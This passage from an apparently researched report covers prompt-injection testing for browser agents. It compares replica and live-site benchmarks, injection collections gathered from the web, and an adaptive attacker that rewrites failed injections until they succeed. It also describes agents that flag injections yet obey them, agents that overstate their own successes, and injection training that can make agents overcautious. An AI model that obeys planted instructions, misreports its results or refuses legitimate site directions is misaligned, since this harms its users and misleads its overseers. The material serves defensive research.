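| OpenWebRL-4B (live sites) | 74.1% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| WebHarbor-4B (copies) | 81.2% | 70.4% | 75.8% |

The first two rows come from OpenWebRL. WebHarbor followed the same test procedure, but at another time, when the sites may have changed or blocked different traffic.

The scores also leave out invalid trials, such as those that ran into a CAPTCHA. In WebHarbor's later analysis, only 139 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were valid for all three agents. If the published scores exclude different tasks for different agents, the averages aren't directly comparable. Applying the team's overall rates of blocked and outdated tasks would leave about 190 tasks on Online-Mind2Web and 500 on WebVoyager. With that many tasks, the 3.4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web could be due to chance.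 The 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is probably too large to be chance, although differences in test conditions could still explain it.

Both the sites and the training tasks differed. Many of WebHarbor-4B's tasks required a login or changed stored data, so its advantage may come from those tasks rather than the copies. A cleaner test would run the same tasks on the live sites and their copies, but this is only possible for tasks that do no harm on a live site. The team trained a single model once, so they can't show how much the result varies between runs.

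It's also odd that WebHarbor-4B improved so much more on live sites than on unfamiliar tasks on copied sites. Its verifier score on the 306 tasks was 30.0%, barely above the starting model's 29.1%, though its score from the model judge rose more, from 35.5% to 41.5%. GPT-4.1 scored the model during training and also judged the WebVoyager test, so some of the live gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4.1 accepts. This doesn't explain the gap between WebHarbor-4B and OpenWebRL-4B, because OpenWebRL-4B had the same advantage.

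For injection, the largest limitation is that the live tests barely cover tasks done while logged in, when an injection does the most damage. None of Online-Mind2Web's tasks requires a login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 explicitly asks the agent to sign in. The copies may have taught the model to look things up on live sites, but the comparison barely tests how it handles a live account and doesn't test how it handles an attacker. WebHarbor's ethics statement warns that good results on the copies don't guarantee safe behavior on live sites.

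### Putting the disturbances back

Developers can add some features of live websites to an offline site. In *WebForge*, one model plans a task and a second builds a small website for it. A third repairs the site and adds pop-up adverts, cookie prompts and simulated network delays. A fourth checks in a real browser that the task is possible. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the final check.

Yuan and colleagues did not run agents on the same sites with and without these additions, so we don't know how much they matter. They report that fewer tasks passed the final check when they removed the repair stage, but this measures the quality of the sites, not whether the pop-ups made them more realistic.

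According to the paper, its sites have no server behind them, their designs are generated, and a shop has tens or hundreds of products, while a live one may have millions. The sites also can't reproduce live prices, several people using a site at once, or data that must stay consistent between sessions. The lack of other users is the most serious of these gaps for injection training, because the attacker is another user.

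*WebForge* cites an outside benchmark of 100 hard tasks, which ranked the leading models in the same order, as evidence that its scores carry over to live websites. That benchmark lists only three models, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six. The third model was also GPT-5, while *WebForge* tested GPT-5.2. *WebForge* acknowledges that it did not formally study the correlation.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with and without disturbances. It tested eight models on ten generated websites with 149 tasks, using a clean version and six disturbed ones. The score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The table gives the average over the eight models.

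| Version | What changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noisy code | Split text, decoy elements and clutter in the DOM | 50% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Distorted layout | Elements change size, rotate or move | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double-click rule, with a notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31% |
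| Double-click rule, no notice | The same, without an explanation | 26% |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every version, and pop-ups raised their average number of steps from 7 to 9.7, so the tasks remained easy for people. The paper's text gives a range of 34.6% to 50.1% for the disturbed sites, but those averages include the clean runs, which makes the drop look smaller than it was.

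These numbers don't measure the gap between replicas and the live web, because the researchers chose the severity of each disturbance. Few live sites lose a third of clicks, and hardly any require a double-click to open a page, yet the double-click rule caused the largest drop. The pop-up result is probably the most relevant to ordinary browsing. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better. Bai and colleagues tested only one disturbance at a time, while a live page can combine several.

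The results suggest that disturbances can lower the attack completion rate in injection tests without making agents harder to fool, because struggling agents finish fewer attacks. The developer should also add disturbances to the clean runs and keep tracking the diversion rate. Disturbances also made agents worse at judging their own work. Under the double-click rules, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they actually had, so an agent's assurance that nothing went wrong is poor evidence.

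The two double-click versions could also be used to test whether an agent is overcautious. The notice on the page is a legitimate instruction that the user never gave, and an agent needs it to do the task. The notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0%, but GLM-4.6V's score barely changed, from 20.5% to 20.8%. A developer could run both versions before and after injection training. If the notice stops helping after training, the agent has probably learned to ignore the site's own instructions along with the attacker's.

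### Live scores are unreliable too

Comparing a replica with the live web requires a reliable live score. Akkil and colleagues had two people check each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks and found many reasons why two live runs may give different results. Over 75 tasks contain fixed dates that later testers had to replace, and a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. Some tasks depend on which shops are open "now". About 15% of the tasks have answers that a model may already know or can find with one search. The agent can also leave the intended site and find the answer elsewhere.

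Testers ran and graded the tasks in different ways. Of the 11 published evaluations that Akkil and colleagues compare, only three state the country from which the agent ran, and only three explain how they counted CAPTCHAs. The makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, although many were difficult but possible. They also checked by hand the runs that their automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, but not those marked as successful, which could only raise the score.

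The researchers rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks with a required website, dates calculated on the day of the test and written grading rules. Testers may solve a CAPTCHA by hand and may repeat a run only if something outside the agent caused the failure. Under these rules, two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of outcomes. OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of tasks on this version, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported for the original benchmark. It completed every task on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com.

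The new benchmark drops easy tasks, adds harder ones and counts an answer from the wrong site as a failure, so the 18-point difference doesn't measure how wrong OpenAI's figure was. Most of the researchers work at Emergence AI, which developed a competing web agent. Still, their audit shows that a live score depends heavily on choices that testers often don't report. Microsoft similarly found that one model's live score moved by more than fifteen points with the type of connection. Most of WebHarbor's differences between copies and live sites are smaller than that, so some of them may come from variation in the live runs.

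### The dispute over realism

Akkil and colleagues doubt that agents trained on simulated sites or saved copies will cope with real websites, because simulated sites offer few designs and kinds of interaction, and saved copies keep the agent from exploring freely. Yuan and colleagues write that clean test sites systematically overstate how robust agents are. They don't back this with a comparison experiment, but the lower scores with pop-ups in *StressWeb* support the general idea.

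Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, defend the use of controlled sites for comparing models. They accept that a sandbox may omit things an agent will meet in use, but they argue that comparing two models requires the same conditions for both, and a live site can change between runs. They regard controlled and live tests as complementary and want each score reported with the conditions behind it. Their position paper offers arguments but no new measurements.

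Tests on live websites aren't necessarily realistic either. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that Browser Use scored about 90% on WebVoyager but only 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks use live websites, but Online-Mind2Web covers more sites and had stricter human grading. Site variety and careful grading may matter as much as using live pages.

The two sides disagree less once it's clear what a developer wants to claim. On a controlled site, a developer can show that training made an agent more resistant by repeating the same attack on the same page and changing only the model. These tests can't measure how often attacks succeed against people's agents on the live web, because the developer sets the ranking, the moderation and the number of attackers in advance. That rate is also hard to measure on live sites, because a developer shouldn't plant attacks on other people's pages.

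Live sites are useful for testing how the agent behaves when there is no attack. After injection training, the developer can give it ordinary lookup tasks on live sites to check whether it has become too suspicious to close cookie dialogs, follow the site's own directions and finish. The critics are right that a replica alone is unlikely to reveal this problem, because its harmless pages contain only the clutter that the developer thought to include.

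### Testing a replica before training on it

To check whether scores from two versions of a benchmark are comparable, Zhu and colleagues suggest running the same reference agents on both, on paired tasks where possible. If every agent's score shifts by about the same amount and the agents keep their order, the scores can appear together as linked versions. Otherwise, they need separate rankings. With WebHarbor, the four agents kept their order, but their scores shifted by anywhere from 4.4 to 18.8 points, so this rule would probably require separate rankings.

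The same method can compare a replica with its original. On the live site, the developer should keep traffic low, follow the site's rules on automated visits and use only tasks that read information.

1. **Record how the live site varies.** Open the main types of page several times over a week, from two locations, logged out and, where the rules allow, with a test account. Note what changes, what loads late, and which dialogs and adverts appear.
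2. **Compare what the agent receives.** Run the agent's own software on matching pages and compare the length of the input, the number of frames and the amount of text that strangers wrote. If the live page has two hundred reviews and the copy has five, planted text will stand out far more in the copy.
3. **Write paired tasks.** Prepare about 200 lookup tasks that are possible on both sites, with the same wording, and check the live answers on the day of the test. Tasks that change stored data can run only on the copy, so the comparison doesn't cover them.
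4. **Run several agents on both sites.** Use at least five agents of different strengths, including the one that will go into training. Keep the software, step limit and judge the same, and alternate between the sites during the same few days. Count blocked runs separately, and report the scores with and without them.
5. **Run the live test twice.** The difference between the two live scores shows how much the live site varies by itself. A gap between copy and live site that is no larger than this isn't evidence of a poor copy.
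6. **Calculate the shift for each agent.** Suppose an agent succeeds only on the copy in 35 of the 200 tasks and only on the live site in 15. The shift is 20 tasks, or 10 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Check whether the shifts are similar for all agents and whether the agents keep their order.
7. **Add the missing features one at a time.** Put cookie dialogs into the copy and repeat the test, then do the same with adverts and delays. Keep those that bring the scores closer to the live ones. A feature that lowers every score without closing the gap between agents may only be making the copy harder.
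8. **Measure what the agent reads.** On the live site, the newest genuine review can stand in for a planted one. Search the agent's saved input for it and record the share of runs in which the agent read it, then do the same on the copy. Repeat this for seller descriptions and adverts. If the agent reads the newest review in 10% of live runs and 80% of runs on the copy, move the planted review or correct the attack rates for the difference. This test can't show how many malicious reviews the moderators would remove.
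9. **See whether a model can tell the two apart.** Show a model single pages from both sites, in the form the agent receives them, and ask which are copies. If it does much better than half right, find out what gives the copy away, such as a local address or a missing advert, and remove it. Otherwise the agent could learn to be careful only where it recognizes the training site.
10. **Set the limits before looking at the results.** Decide in advance how large and how uneven a shift is acceptable. A copy that fails can still be useful for finding faults in the training program, but its attack rates shouldn't stand in for live ones. Repeat the test whenever the live site has a major redesign.

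## How planted attacks compare with attacks found on live pages

A replica can match its original on all these checks and still contain unrealistic attacks. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or their models wrote the planted text. An agent trained on such text might learn to resist that style of writing but still obey instructions written by a real attacker. Several groups have now collected injections from live pages, which developers can compare with planted ones.

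### From a million pages to 38,675 pairs

BrowseSafe++ (October 2026) extends the BrowseSafe benchmark with injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, drew candidates from pages the agent read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. A classifier running alongside the agent flagged about 603,000 of these pages. The team also included as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 suspicious text patterns, which brought the total to 1,152,315 candidates.

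After removing duplicates and masking personal information, the researchers asked three models, twice each, whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. They kept pages that got at least four yes votes out of six, and 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed.

These pages came from real users' browsing, so the team could not publish them unaltered. A language model replaced names, brands and contact details with fictional ones and wrote new prose for the rest of the page, but left the injection unchanged. A stronger model checked the result, and people looked at about one page in ten. The team then made two copies of each page, one with the injection and one without, and produced both as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

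Later checks removed more pages, leaving 32,187 pairs with injections seen on live sites. Another 6,488 pairs reuse injections from the older benchmark, for a total of 38,675. Each pair also has a user task, its expected answer and the attacker's goal.

### What the attackers wrote, and where

Four of the 24 attack types account for 71% of the pairs. These injections give the agent a new role, lead it through a chain of steps, point it to a supposedly available tool, or tell it to ignore its earlier instructions. Of the 18 placements, ordinary paragraphs, user-generated posts, shared documents, messages and code-hosting pages hold 90% of the injections.

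Chen and colleagues label 96% of the injections as explicit, 3% as indirect and 1% as stealthy. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. Few replicas would reproduce this mismatch, because their developers usually write the page and the attack in the same language.

The mix of attacks on live pages also changes over time, so a developer who copied the 2025 mix would already be training on an outdated one. The team had seen 481 distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Injections that assign the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

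Relatively few of the live injections in the collection come from pages like the lamp shop's. News sites and blogs account for 11,713, marketplaces for 1,082, and checkout pages for 69.

### What the collection can't show

All the live pages come from the users of one agent. The team doesn't report how many pages the agent read, so the collection can't show how often users encounter injections. Some of the injections may also be tests that curious users or security researchers planted in their own documents.

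The selection method probably explains part of the bluntness. A page entered the collection only if a classifier or a text pattern flagged it, and both detect direct commands more easily than misleading delivery notes. The six votes then removed anything that most of the models did not classify as an attack. The 96% therefore applies only to injections that current detectors can find, and the share among all injections may be lower.

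The placements aren't always the original ones either. The team required each injection to appear in all four page views, and when one failed this check, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again. This favors visible text. But the collection lists 246 injections in HTML comments, which can't appear in a screenshot, so the check can't have worked exactly as described.

The rewriting also leaves the injection as almost the only prose on the finished page that the rewriting model did not write. A detector or an agent could learn to notice the change of author, and the clean twin doesn't prevent this, because it has nothing in the injection's place. The team's tests all use rewritten pages, so they don't show how much this matters on untouched ones.

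### Surveys of the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the public web instead of one agent's traffic. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches by hand, in groups where possible, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. This is a minimum, because the search missed unfamiliar wording and most text in other languages. Further cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

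The results look very different from BrowseSafe++.

| | BrowseSafe++ | Khodayari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pages | Pages that one deployed agent read | Public web archive and server scans |
| Method of selection | Classifier and text patterns, then votes by three models | Known phrases, then human review |
| Injections | 38,675, of which 32,187 from live pages | 15,387 |
| Most common location | Paragraphs, user posts, shared documents | Custom HTTP headers |
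| Hidden from human visitors | About 8%, judging by placement | 87% |
| Aimed at stealing data | 18% | 13 cases, or 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 injections in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. None of the four page views in BrowseSafe++ includes these headers. An ordinary browser agent would never read those injections, though a program that downloads raw responses might. Some of the data-theft cases in BrowseSafe++ also come from the older benchmark, so the share of data theft on live pages alone may be lower than 18%.

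On the Common Crawl pages in the public survey, the site's own operator wrote 80.6% of the injections, and contributors such as employers posting job adverts wrote 17.6%. Commenters and forum users, who are in the same position as the attacker in the lamp review, wrote only 1.8%, or 220 injections. The survey may undercount these attackers because Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login.

Many site operators who put injections on their pages aren't attacking users. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 injections meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking an AI to include a certain word in a form. The largest group, 8,894 injections, is meant to make the AI produce garbage or otherwise fail. A browser agent should ignore a command to produce nonsense, but if a shop posts a notice that automated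 buyers may not check out, the agent should report that rule to its user.

The researchers grouped injections that share most of their words and found that 54 templates covered 95% of all cases. Old injections also persist. Of the pages they could find in the Internet Archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

Google ran a similar search on several Common Crawl snapshots and published the results in April 2026. It filtered pages using text patterns, then the Gemini model, then human reviewers. The search found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers.

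Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. They did see the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, has described injections that obscure their text or appear only after the page has loaded. Khodayari and colleagues note that neither this report nor Google's gives an estimate of how common injections are. The page-by-page evidence therefore suggests that live injections exist in the thousands and that most of the ones researchers can find are crude.

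### Replaying attacks word for word

Crude attacks rarely work on current models. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 BrowseSafe++ tasks each, without changing the injections. The agents carried out the attacker's goal on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks.

Khodayari and colleagues got similar results in a narrower test. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with distinct injections, in each of four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML. Plain text removes the markup that shows a sentence was hidden. But the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of the HTML runs, mostly because the pages were too long, so some of the apparent resistance came from models failing to read the page.

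Attacks from published benchmarks also become less effective as models change. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, replayed the pages of VPI-Bench on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the original tests, Browser Use agents started the attacker's task in nearly every run with a pop-up, while the two newer models did so in 1 of 30 pop-up runs. On the mail and chat pages, the newer models started the task in 5 of 20 runs, mostly by opening an outside site, where a login page stopped them.

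The replay had only 25 runs per model and used different agent software, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from the models. The remaining weakness is where a stranger can most easily add text, which is another reason not to train mostly on pop-ups.

Saban also wrote attacks by hand, some from the published descriptions of WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE. They succeeded in 2 of 158 runs of multi-step tasks on the same two models, and in none of the 140 runs left after he excluded one task with a faulty answer key. He argues that the high success rates in earlier papers come more from machine-optimised wording than from the kind of attack. His evidence is indirect, because most of those papers did not release their optimised text. His one automated attacker, which added random words to the hand-written attacks, also failed in all 100 runs, but it had at most five attempts at each combination.

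### Rewriting after each failure

BrowseSafe-Adapt, the attack program that accompanies BrowseSafe++, tests the effect of wording more directly because it starts from the same injections that failed. Each agent works in a sandbox with the page, invented private data, and tools for mail, files and messages. A verifier checks whether the attacker achieved the goal.

The program first tries the injection as written. If it fails, the verifier lists the unmet parts of the goal, a critic model reads the run to work out why, and a generator model rewrites the injection. The generator can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The program then resets the sandbox and tries again, up to 64 attempts in total.

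The program groups its attempts by strategy and by the part of the goal that failed, so that it doesn't keep producing variations of one idea. It then picks a group that has come close to success or has had few attempts. It occasionally returns to the original injection and the best versions so far.

| Agent | As written | After rewriting | Goals that change the answer | Goals that change stored data |
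|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The average rate after rewriting is 78.79%, and the highest, for Kimi K2, is 95.41%. In both figures, a task counts as lost if any of the 64 attempts succeeded, so they aren't comparable with the single-attempt rates in earlier sections. The average also combines goals that vary widely in seriousness. Judging from the reported percentages, about 700 of the 1,024 goals required only a change in the agent's answer, such as an added recommendation. Changing the delivery address in the lamp shop is the kind of goal in the last column, where the average is 63%.

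The loop tunes each injection to one agent, one page and one user request, using the agent's answer after every attempt. A hostile reviewer on a live site lacks these advantages and doesn't know what the next customer will ask for. But anyone can gain similar advantages by practising with a commercial agent on their own copy of a shop. The true risk probably lies between the two columns, and replaying only observed injections would greatly underestimate it.

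### Recognizing an injection and resisting it

The clean twins allow a strict test of detectors because they have the same topics and layouts as the attacked pages. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 16 models the team asked to classify pages, with an F1 score of about 91% in each text view, but it also flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of the clean pages but missed more attacks.

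Chen and colleagues also trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, called BrowseSafe-Guard. During training, a detector gives a score *f* to the attacked page *x*⁺ and its clean twin *x*⁻. Besides the usual penalty for misclassifying either page, it pays

λ · log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))),

where *m* is the gap that the developer wants between the two scores and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With *m* at 0.5, two pages with equal scores cost 0.97 before weighting, and a gap of 1 in the right direction costs 0.47. The detector therefore gains by attending to whatever differs between the twins.

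The text detector reached an F1 score of 98% on HTML and 93% on the other text views, and it flagged 1% to 7% of clean pages. Its training and test pages came from the same pipeline and shared the same style of rewriting, so its lead over general models may shrink on pages from other sources.

A model can recognize an attack and still follow it. The team had 15 models carry out the user's task on each attacked page, and separately tested whether each model flagged the injection when used as a classifier. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had also flagged it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

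The test probably exaggerates these rates. The instructions told the agent to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, and the judge counted any movement toward the injection, even adopting its tone. The rates measure diversion more than completed attacks, which helps explain why Sonnet 5 followed so many injections here but met the attacker's full goal on only 2.05% of tasks when the text was unchanged. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same behavior in six runs, where a model warned about an injection and obeyed it anyway. The training reward should therefore depend on what the agent does, because an agent rewarded for naming the attack may learn to do only that.

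Replaying the original injections can make a defense look much more effective than it is against an attacker that rewrites them. With the text detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 94.5% of the pages with original injections were blocked, and the injections' success rate fell by two-thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%. The rewriting attacker's success rate after 64 attempts fell by only a tenth, from 93.55% to 84.18%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, mostly because the detector blocked some clean pages.

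### Using found attacks in a replica

For the lamp shop, the developer should start with injections found in user posts and marketplaces and check that each one fits the shop's review form. Many of the attackers' goals won't be possible in the replica because they need a tool or site that it lacks. The developer can keep the wording and replace the goal with one the shop supports, such as changing the delivery address. The edited text is no longer an attack found on a live page, so the developer should also keep some unedited injections in the set and score them only on whether the agent starts to follow them.

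Copying the observed frequencies would waste training. Injections that appeal to the agent's emotions make up 14 of the 38,675, so an agent would meet one in about 2,800 attacked episodes. A reasonable compromise is to draw half of the attacks by observed frequency and spread the other half evenly over the 24 types, so that each type appears in at least one in 48 attacked episodes. For rare types, the developer will need a model to write more examples, since repeating the same 14 texts would teach the agent to recognize those texts.

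The clean pages need the same features as the attacked pages. If a quarter of the attacks are in a different language from the page, some honest reviews should be too. The planted review and its harmless replacement should also come from the same kind of author. The developer can have one model lightly rephrase both, or insert real reviews unchanged into the clean pages.

Test and training attacks should be split by template and by date. A random split would put near-copies of the same text on both sides, because a few templates cover most cases. The developer can group injections that share most of their words and assign each whole group to either training or testing. Training on injections first seen before April 2026 would leave 11,198 later ones for testing, minus any that belong to a training group. The later injections include 91 combinations of type, placement and goal that had not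 appeared before.

The developer first replays the held-out injections word for word, then uses them as starting points for an adaptive attacker that played no part in training. That attacker should be able to do only what a reviewer can, so it can change the text of its review but can't move it to the top of the page or exceed the length limit. The developer should report changed answers separately from changed addresses, and save the exact text of every attempt and the version of every model. Saban found that four of the six attack papers he audited tested a model that is no longer available and did not release their optimised text, so nobody can repeat those results exactly.
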